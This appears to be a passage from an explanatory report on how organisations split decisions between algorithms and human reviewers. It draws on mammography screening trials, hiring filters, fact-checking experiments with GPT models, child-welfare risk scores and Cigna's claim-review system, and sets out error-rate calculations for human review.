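Every rule so far fails when the model is wrong but highly confident, because the case never reaches a person. Such errors are most likely when new cases differ from the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this with models that classify satellite and similar images. On clean images, confidence was related to accuracy, so setting aside the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. As the images degraded further, this gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes such models as "over-confidently wrong". Its tests included cancer images from a hospital system that had not supplied the training data.

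Raising the threshold does little to prevent such errors. Designers need a separate check for unfamiliar cases, and they need to decide in advance what happens when it finds one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, includes a fallback of this kind for cases outside the range of the training data.

Checking cases one at a time can still miss a change, such as the grant office's new form that asks for monthly income. The training data contains some very poor households, so no single application looks unusual. The average income of a day's applicants would reveal the problem, so the office should monitor whole batches and stop automatic decisions when the batches shift.

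### Mammography in Sweden and Germany

The best field evidence on using an algorithm to allocate experts' attention comes from breast screening. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every woman's X-rays, and most of the women have no cancer. Two large studies used AI to direct this work.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Who got AI | Chance decided | Radiologists decided, one examination at a time |
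| Decided by the AI | Whether one or two radiologists read the examination | Which examinations to tag "normal" and when to raise an alert |
| Decided by radiologists | The result of every examination | The result of every examination |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without | 6.7 with AI, 5.7 without (adjusted) |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | No direct comparison |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 with AI, 1.76 without | Left to later follow-up |

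In MASAI, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. Since the trial tested the triage and the marks together, its results can't show how much each contributed to the higher detection rate.

Screening can find more cancers and still miss others, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and says that all participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025. In the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the rate with AI was 0.88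 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but the trial was too small to establish a reduction. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening 73.8%, a statistically significant difference, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

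It still mattered that a radiologist read the low-scoring screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past screenings. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. With the older version, MASAI's rule would have sent about one in eight of those cancers to a single radiologist. If the software had closed these cases itself, nobody would have found the cancers at that screening. An upgrade also changes which women get a second reader, even though the written rule stays the same.

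*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a German study, used a different design. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before reading. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, the AI showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

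Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI software and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. The adjusted difference persisted in many checks, but it depends on a correction that the randomised Swedish trial did not need. Much of the increase in detection came from very early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have become dangerous.

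Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had closed every examination it tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The simulation counts only cancers that somebody found. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 on the others, so they may have missed cancers in those tagged normal. Among these examinations, they found 20 cancers in about 155,000 when at least one radiologist used the AI software, and 25 in about 107,000 when neither did. The difference may have other causes, since there were so few cancers and radiologists chose whether to use the software, but it is what one would expect if the tag made them look less carefully. Interval cancers would give a better test, but the study left them to a follow-up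 after two to three years.

Another design lets the AI refer cases to people but not dismiss them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study of this design, called ScreenTrustCAD. The AI read the images independently, and the two radiologists reading them did not see its results. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a panel of radiologists even if neither of the two had selected it.

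*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial of software that does decide cases by itself. In 900 people with diabetes, an AI diagnosed eye disease without a specialist checking the images. It caught 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set in advance with the US regulator. These results support automating that test, whereas the mammography results support the smaller step of using AI to decide how many people look at an image.

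### Early filters in hiring

In hiring, software can make final decisions at a stage that looks preparatory. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the manager interviews the top 20. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the software has already rejected 180 people.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, analysed this for a municipality that was considering a commercial recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. They used documents and more than ten hours of interviews with staff and the supplier to work out three ways to fit the tool into the existing process.

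| Use of the tool | Who assesses the candidates | Who can reject a low-ranked candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting applications and checking mandatory requirements | Recruiters and the hiring manager score everyone who meets them | People |
| Replacing the first scoring by staff | Staff meet to choose a shortlist, with the AI's ranking in front of them | People, influenced by the ranking |
| Ranking with a cut-off | Staff see only those above the cut-off | The software alone |

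In the second arrangement, people still decide on every candidate, but they no longer arrive at the meeting with their own opinions. They can accept the ranking without effort, but to depart from it they have to go through a candidate's full set of scores. In the third, they can't depart from it for anyone below the cut-off, since no person has assessed those candidates. Brännström and colleagues conclude that neither the recruiter nor the hiring manager could then check that the rejected candidates were treated fairly, or properly take responsibility for the rejections. They analysed plans before the municipality had installed anything, so their results show who would be able to decide, not how people behaved. Even in the first arrangement, the tool automatically rejects anyone who fails a mandatory requirement.

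A cut-off of this kind also differs from Chow's rule because the employer sets it by the number of interviews it can hold, not by how certain the software's predictions are. The candidates ranked 20th and 21st may have almost identical scores, yet the software automatically rejects the second. Under Chow's rule, people would review the doubtful candidates on both sides of the line, and the software would reject only those very unlikely to be suitable.

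Like the grant office, the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have turned out, so a bad ranking is hard to notice. If the software consistently gives low scores to good candidates who write in short sentences, the employer will still find someone suitable among those it interviews, and the process will seem to work. Interviewing a few randomly chosen candidates from below the cut-off would give the employer some evidence of whom the ranking misses. Any office that refuses applications automatically needs a similar audit.

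## Choosing the role from measured human accuracy

To divide cases between an algorithm and its staff, an office has to know how often the staff would be right, which depends partly on what they see. A caseworker who sees a score of 0.95 may distrust it, or trust it so much that they skip the file. Learning-to-defer methods usually estimate people's accuracy from past decisions and treat it as fixed. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead measure how accurate people are after seeing each possible score, and use those measurements to calculate the best arrangement. The August 2026 version of their paper includes two experiments and a projection for a newer AI model.

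### Comparing people with the algorithm at each score

The method applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The algorithm produces a calibrated score *x*, the probability that the statement is true. V(*x*) is the probability that a person who has seen *x* and examined the statement gives the right answer. If people who see a score of 0.57 classify 64% of those statements correctly, V(0.57) is 0.64.

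Nobody needs an experiment to find the algorithm's own accuracy at the same score. It answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when *x* is below, so it is right with a probability equal to the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. At 0.57 that is 57%, and at 0.24 it is 76%. The rule for each case is then

- if V(*x*) is at least as high as the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, show a person the score and let them decide
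- if V(*x*) is lower, let the algorithm decide.

Someone who made the best use of the score would never do worse than the algorithm, because they could always copy its answer. Automation therefore improves accuracy only where people misuse the score. Choosing a role does not require knowing how they misuse it, since V(*x*) already includes the effects of distrust, double counting and skipped checks. The framework of Amin and colleagues is more useful for finding a remedy, because it separates overlap from misuse, while V(*x*) measures only their combined effect.

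To estimate V(*x*), an office needs cases with known answers and the decisions people made on those cases after seeing the scores. If staff already work with scores, existing records may be enough. The rule as stated counts only correct answers, so an office that also counts the cost of staff time would automate more.

### Why a convex V favours showing the exact score

A designer can also show something vaguer than the score, such as "likely true". Suppose the software shows the same message for two equally large groups of statements, one scored 0.4 and the other 0.6. People who see the message can infer that a statement has a 0.5 chance of being true, so their accuracy is V(0.5). If they saw the exact scores, their accuracy would be the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6).

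The function V is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. The average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is then at least as high as V(0.5), and the same holds for any other scores the designer might combine. So if V is convex, combining scores never helps, and people should see the exact score on every case they receive.

V can have another shape if people's effort depends heavily on the score. Suppose they check a statement carefully when the score is 0.5 and are right 70% of the time, but consider the matter nearly settled at 0.4 or 0.6 and are right only 65% of the time. Hiding the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 would then raise their accuracy to 70%. Dell'Acqua's argument that a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions relies on this kind of effect.

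These calculations assume that a message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys. Under this assumption, people are equally accurate with "70%" and "likely true" if both convey the same probability. They are also equally accurate whether a message of 0.7 covers only cases scored 0.7 or an equal mix of cases scored 0.5 and 0.9. People can still be biased or make less effort, provided that the bias and effort depend only on the probability.

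It fails when the person and the algorithm rely on much the same evidence. In the extreme case, the person already knows everything the algorithm knows. If a message of 0.5 covers only cases scored 0.5, the person is guessing too and gets half of them right. If the same message covers an equal mix of cases scored 0 and 1, the person gets them all right.

### Measuring V with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on fact-checking. They took 41,969 statements from the FEVEROUS database, which annotators wrote from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. About 65% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without access to the web. The researchers calculated a raw score for each statement from the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word, then calibrated the scores against the labels. The AI alone was right on 73.3% of the statements.

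In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements, for a total of 45,030 judgements. They saw each statement with the AI's score and a link to a Google search, then entered their own probability that the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a further $20. After judging each statement, they saw the right answer.

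Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI, but not at the same scores.

| AI's score | AI alone is right | People who see the score are right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | The AI, answering "false" |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | A person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | A person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | The AI, answering "true" |

Suppose an AI gives a score of 0.57 to a statement that a footballer joined a club in a certain year. The AI would answer "true" and have a 57% chance of being right. A person who sees the score and can search the web has a 64% chance, so the statement and its score go to a person. Over 1,000 such statements, this avoids 70 errors, though 360 remain. If the score were 0.81, the AI should answer "true" by itself.

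People did better than the AI only for scores from 0.33 to 0.69. The estimated V was roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. The best arrangement was therefore to automate all cases outside that range and show people the exact score for those inside it.

### Testing the predictions

The second stage tested whether such calculations predict what people do. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), a plan registered in advance, specified five arrangements and their thresholds. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each arrangement. When participants saw no scores, they learned only what share of the statements they could be shown was true.

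| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in stage two | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides the clear cases, people see scores on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides the clear cases, people judge the rest without scores | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything, with exact scores | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
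| People decide everything, without scores | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

(The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.)

When people decided every case with the exact scores in view, they were 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best mix, and the work took more than twice as much human time. They were also about one point less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that must leave every decision to a person should still show the scores, because they raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

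Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases. Once the AI had taken the clear ones, showing people its scores on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. V is fairly flat in the middle range, so people judge a statement scored 0.45 about as well as one scored 0.60. An office in the same position could leave the score off the caseworker's screen with almost no loss.

Statistically combining people's own probability estimates with the AI's scores would hardly have helped either. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more often than the best mix in the experiment.

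The three-level signal, called "stoplight", replaced each score with the average of its group. People saw 0.24 for any score below 0.40, 0.57 for scores from 0.40 up to 0.68, and 0.81 for anything higher. People who saw this signal were as accurate as those who saw exact scores, so an office could use a simpler display without losing much accuracy. Participants saw numbers, not colours, so the experiment doesn't show whether a red, yellow or green light would work as well.

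The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results, but this is a weaker test for the first two arrangements, because the AI decided more than half of the statements and the researchers calculated its accuracy on those from its scores. In the arrangements where people decided everything, two of the three differences were larger than chance would easily explain. One arose because people with exact scores did 1.2 points worse in the second stage. The other arose because the assumption failed. People without scores did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. Neither difference changed which arrangement was best.

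The method also accounts for what people infer from being given a case. Suppose the AI declares every statement scored above 0.58 true and sends the rest to people without showing them the scores. Based on their unaided record on those statements, people would get 61.2% right. Using V at the statements' average score gives a prediction of 65.3%, because people who know that the AI has removed most of the true statements will be less inclined to answer "true". The experiment's five arrangements did not include this one, so the difference is only a calculation.

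### Less effort and too much confidence

People worked less when the AI's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. Across all statements, they consulted outside sources in 63% of cases when they saw scores and 69% when they didn't. The reduced effort seems to have done little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it lowered the accuracy people could have reached from their own evidence by 2.7 points for scores below 0.25 and had almost no effect at other scores.

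Overconfidence mattered more. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. They made these mistakes even though they saw the right answer after every statement. In the log-odds formula from the radiology experiment, someone who correctly combined two independent sources would give each a weight of 1. The participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. The radiologists, by contrast, had given the AI's evidence far too little weight but had not overweighted their own.

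According to the researchers' model, removing the participants' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how much weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. This is a guess based on two experiments with different tasks, and they did not preregister this part of the analysis. If they are right, telling amateurs that the AI is reliable would help little.

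Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of exaggerating the scores so that people would follow them. The display would show 1 for every score of at least 0.75 and 0 for every score up to 0.32, with smaller distortions in between. Predicted accuracy was 73.5% with unaltered scores. It would rise to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated scores at face value, but fall to 73.3% once they learned what the displayed numbers meant.

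### Why each office has to measure its own V

The best display can differ between tasks. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse loan applications. Some saw an AI's probability, and others saw only whether it was above a threshold. Specialists who saw only whether it was above 50% were 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full probability and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full probability.

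The specialists' own judgements added no useful information to the AI's, so when they departed from its advice they were usually wrong. The simpler signal led them to do so less often. If automation had been an option, letting the AI decide everything would have been more accurate still. Fact-checkers did have information of their own about the uncertain statements, and a vaguer signal did not help them.

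An office therefore can't use another group's V. The grant office's middle scores, 0.30 and 0.70, lie just outside the range in which fact-checkers did better than the AI. If the office used the fact-checkers' V, it would automate all 10,000 applications, even though its own reviewers, who phone applicants, are right in 92% of cases.

Even an office's own V is an average over different cases with the same score. A phone call may settle one application scored 0.70, while another depends on business accounts that reviewers often misread. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a case's features to estimate how often people would err with and without extra information, such as an AI's prediction. The system then shows the information where it reduces errors most, within a limit on how often it may do so. On benchmark datasets, this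 did better than always or never showing the information. In two studies, people who saw the information when the system chose to show it did better than, or about as well as, people who chose for themselves when to see it. The method needs more data because the designer must collect decisions made both with and without the information.

The benefit of adjusting for differences between people seems to vary by setting. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that separate policies for stronger and weaker fact-checkers would add at most half a point. Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted a gain of 2.5 points from choosing a separate threshold for each loan specialist.

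### Projecting to a newer model

A better AI gives more scores near 0 and 1. If people respond to a given score as they did before, a designer can use the old V and the new scores to calculate the best arrangement without another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything, with scores | Best mix | Cases for people in the best mix |
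|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web access, Sol would do almost as well alone as in the best mix. People would still receive 13.9% of the cases, but most of these have scores near the edges of the range from 0.33 to 0.69, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. Requiring people to decide every case would lower accuracy by 1.6 points with GPT-4o and by 3.7 points with Sol, or 370 more errors in 10,000 cases. The loss is larger with Sol because more cases have extreme scores, and people give those scores too little weight.

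The figures for Sol are calculated from the 2024 data on human judgements. No participant worked with Sol, and there is reason to expect that people who do would be less accurate than the calculation implies. GPT-4o had no web access in the experiment, so participants could use Google to find information it lacked, but Sol can search the web. Statements that Sol still rates as uncertain after a search are probably also hard for people to check online. That would make people less accurate in the middle range than they were in 2024, and even the small benefit of involving them could disappear.

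Label errors are another problem. The researchers checked 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that in 12 of them the label was wrong or the answer ambiguous. If that share held for all its apparent errors, Sol's true error rate would be nearer 5% than 14%. A sample of 20 can't establish this, and it leaves out cases where Sol agreed with a wrong label. But the 0.3-point difference between full automation and the best mix is too small to rely on when this many labels are doubtful.

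### What a comparison of accuracy leaves out

All these figures depend on someone having decided the right answer. The fact-checking statements were politically neutral, and most could be checked in an encyclopedia. When people disagree about the answer, as they may over whether a post is hateful, V measures only how often a person agrees with whoever wrote the labels. An algorithm trained on the same labels will tend to score higher than people, even if they have good reasons to disagree with the labels.

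Accuracy also counts every error equally. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. Software that cleared every woman would therefore be right more than 99% of the time but find no cancers.

The method can handle unequal harms if the office measures the two kinds of error separately. Of the 4,000 grant applications scored 0.05, 200 come from eligible people, so the software makes 200 errors if it refuses them all. Suppose caseworkers who see the score approve 120 of the eligible applicants but also 160 ineligible ones. They make 80 wrongful refusals and 160 wrongful grants, or 240 errors, so by accuracy alone the software should decide. But if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the software's errors count as 600 and the caseworkers' as 400, and the applications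 should go to caseworkers.

An average can also hide a group for whom the arrangement works badly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists error rates that differ across subgroups as a risk of deferral systems. Scores that are calibrated overall may be too high for one group and too low for another, so an office should check calibration and estimate V for each group with enough cases.

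Accountability is harder to include in the calculation. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that the instructions for existing radiology software usually make the professional using it responsible for the decision. That makes little sense when no professional has looked at the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital. An organisation may reasonably accept lower accuracy so that a person answers for each decision, and the fact-checking experiment gives an idea of how much accuracy it would lose. But it gains little if that person only confirms what the software proposes.

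Rare failures may not appear in the data. After a change such as the grant office's new income form, the office would overestimate the algorithm's accuracy on the cases it has automated. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate scores when conditions shift slowly, but a sudden change may cause many wrong decisions before anyone has the data to recalibrate.

People's accuracy changes too. In an image-labelling dataset, Mou and colleagues found nine workers who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. An office that measures V in short sessions may therefore overestimate how well staff do over a full day.

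People who see only hard cases may, over time, lose the skill to judge them. The fact-checking experiment could not test this, since each participant judged just eight statements under each arrangement. Nash and colleagues expect that radiologists who no longer see normal X-rays could become less sure of what normal looks like, and suggest sending them a random selection of the X-rays the AI has classed as normal. This would also provide a check on the AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends giving people some tasks that the AI could have done, to maintain their skills.

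The office can use V to estimate how many extra errors such practice would cause. At a score of 0.81, the AI was right on 81% of statements and people were right on 79%, so giving people 1,000 of these statements would add about 20 errors and take up their time. If the practice cases are a random sample and people judge them before seeing the AI's answer, the office also gets new data on the accuracy of both.

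## What a human reviewer needs in order to catch errors

Many organisations have a reviewer check an algorithm's output, either before or after it takes effect. Three rates determine whether this reduces errors. Let *e* be the share of cases that the algorithm gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is

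*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*.

The first term counts the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer adds.

Suppose the grant office replaces its model with a much better one, which is wrong in 2% of the 10,000 applications. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors and reverse 1% of the correct answers. They fix 80 of the model's 200 errors but reverse 98 of its 9,800 correct answers, so review raises the number of errors from 200 to 218.

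Review reduces errors only if *c*/*r* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, the number of right answers for each wrong one. This condition is harder to meet when the algorithm is more accurate. In the earlier example, the grant office's staff overrode 20% of the old model's wrong recommendations and 1.7% of its right ones, a ratio of about 12. The table applies the same two rates to better models.

| Algorithm's error rate | Ratio *c*/*r* needed | Errors before review | Errors after review by the same staff |
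|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Above 7 | 1,250 | 1,150 |
| 2% | Above 49 | 200 | 328 |
| 0.5% | Above 199 | 50 | 211 |

A review step that helped with the old software can therefore do harm after an upgrade, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

Review may still be worthwhile if it catches the most serious errors. Suppose 50 of the new model's 200 errors would leave a household without heating all winter, and the office considers each of these as bad as ten ordinary errors. The model's errors then count as 650. If the reviewers' 80 catches include 40 of the serious errors, the errors they miss count as 210. The 98 errors they add bring the total to 308, provided none of them is serious. Review would then more than halve the harm, even though the number of errors rises from 200 to 218. But if 38 of the 98 added errors were serious, the total would be 650 again, the same as without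 review.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the algorithm

To catch an error, a reviewer needs some evidence besides the algorithm's output. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study how much such evidence helps. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from hundreds of entries in county records. If the model scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the call is labeled "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

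For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some entries, so the screen showed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families decided that more than half of the cases scored too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

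The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since workers consider more than risk.

An "error" in this study is a difference from the recalculated score, which could itself be wrong about the child. Records also change as a case develops, so some recalculated scores may include facts nobody knew at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

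De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had heard the call and could open the records, where the correct entries still appeared. But the workers' good decisions in single cases did not expose the fault in the tool. The researchers suggest that workers might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs, although they might also have trusted the display and stopped consulting the records. An office could instead have staff write down a reason for each override and have someone read the reasons together. If that person found twenty notes about scores that ignored a family's history, they would have evidence of a fault that one note would not reveal.

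According to Allegheny County (2019), the county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018, partly because of an independent evaluation.

People can also avoid an algorithm's errors by paying it little attention, but then its correct scores won't help them much either. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, noticed very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on past records and didn't account for the family's circumstances. Wildeman found no objection in principle to using algorithms.

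An office can keep a reviewer independent with a blind second reading, in which one person decides the case without ever seeing the algorithm's answer and another settles any disagreement. This is stricter than having people answer before they see the algorithm's answer, which did not stop the physicians in the heart-sound experiment from deferring to a failing AI. It also takes a lot of work. If blind readers are wrong in 8% of cases, and their errors are unrelated to those of the new model, they will disagree with it in 968 of the 10,000 cases, and the model will be wrong in only 184 of these. The office could reserve blind readings for its most serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

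### Time to open the file

Reviewers also need time to look at the evidence. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening the patient's file. Cigna's system, PxDx, compares each test or treatment with a list of those the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

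Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds. If this account is right, *c* and *r* were both practically zero, and the doctors' signatures had no effect on the error rate.

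Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, the company said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments and isn't "powered by AI or an algorithm". It added that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment.

Patients can appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. If patients with a wrong denial appeal no more often than others, even perfect handling of appeals would correct only one wrong denial in twenty. Cigna denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a physician, for a $350 vitamin D test. He lost his first appeal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, seven months after it was done.

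Patients sued Cigna in 2023. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports a March 2025 ruling. Under Cigna's insurance plans, a medical director decides whether care is necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met this requirement. The judge rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But he dismissed three plaintiffs' legal claims about PxDx because Cigna had evidence that the system had not denied their insurance claims, and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

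The ruling did not settle how much the doctors reviewed. In August 2026, the two sides were still questioning witnesses. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to file their argument for a class action. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

The call workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, had time to inspect the records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues list this as a likely reason for the workers' success. An office can protect this time by limiting caseloads. Suppose the grant office has 500 hours for review. It could spend three minutes on each of the 10,000 applications, or ten minutes on each of 3,000 chosen at random. If reviewers catch 10% of errors in three minutes and 60% in ten, they will find 20 of the new model's 200 errors the first way and 36 the second way. With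 the second option, the office would also have to admit that nobody had reviewed the other 7,000 applications.

### Attention when errors are rare

A reviewer who handles 100 applications a day with the new model will see about two errors a day. In Dell'Acqua's model of effort, checking each application is worthwhile only if the effort is worth less than 2% of the value of a correct decision. If a reviewer skips most checks, almost all the unchecked decisions will still turn out to be correct. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another face the same problem.

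Telling people to be careful isn't enough to prevent automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. But De-Arteaga and colleagues review research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions.

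Deferring only the least certain cases also gives reviewers a higher proportion of errors to find. Suppose half of the new model's 200 errors are among the 1,000 applications on which it is least confident. Reviewers who see only these, with the same *c* and *r* as before, will fix 40 errors and add 9. This lowers the total from 200 to 169, whereas it rose to 218 when the same people reviewed every application. The office should also have them review a random sample of the other applications, to look for errors the model made with high confidence.

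Planted test cases are another remedy. Airports, for example, insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. The grant office could add five applications with known mistakes to each reviewer's daily 100. About 7% of the cases would then contain an error, so reviewers would find errors more often when they checked. After 40 working days, each reviewer would have seen 200 planted errors, enough for the office to estimate the reviewer's catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. The office can't estimate this rate from the real errors, because nobody knows which cases contain them.

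But reviewers who expect more errors may also reverse more correct answers. If *r* rose from 1% to 1.5%, they would introduce 49 more errors. To offset these, they would have to catch 64.5% of the model's errors instead of 40%. The office should therefore also plant some difficult cases in which it knows the model's answer is right.

### Authority to overrule the algorithm

A reviewer may find an error and still have reasons to let it pass. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) tells the story of Debby Day, who was a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day reviewed claims that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about, and found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. Nurses, not PxDx, had made these mistakes. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation.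 Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial.

This care took time, and Cigna tracked how fast its doctors worked. Day said her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in late 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster. Cigna's doctors had the formal power to approve any claim, but by her account, taking the time to use that power properly counted against them.

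An office can avoid this by judging reviewers on the quality of their decisions as well as their speed. It could fully investigate a random sample of each reviewer's cases, including some where the reviewer agreed with the algorithm. Otherwise, reviewers risk being caught in a mistake only when they override it.

Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be a bad way to show that reviewers are independent. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A perfect reviewer would override the new model in 2% of cases. If the office required 10%, reviewers would have to make 1,000 overrides, and at least 800 of them would be wrong.

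Authority to override an algorithm also does little good when people use it badly. Green cites studies of US courts in which judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a call with the mandatory label but not to investigate one with a low score. This made it harder to leave a child in danger than to investigate a family needlessly. Workers still closed about a third of the calls with the label. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, an office can require an extra step before the decision that risks the worse error. But it should check how often reviewers avoid that decision just to skip the extra step.

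### Skill and the colonoscopy studies

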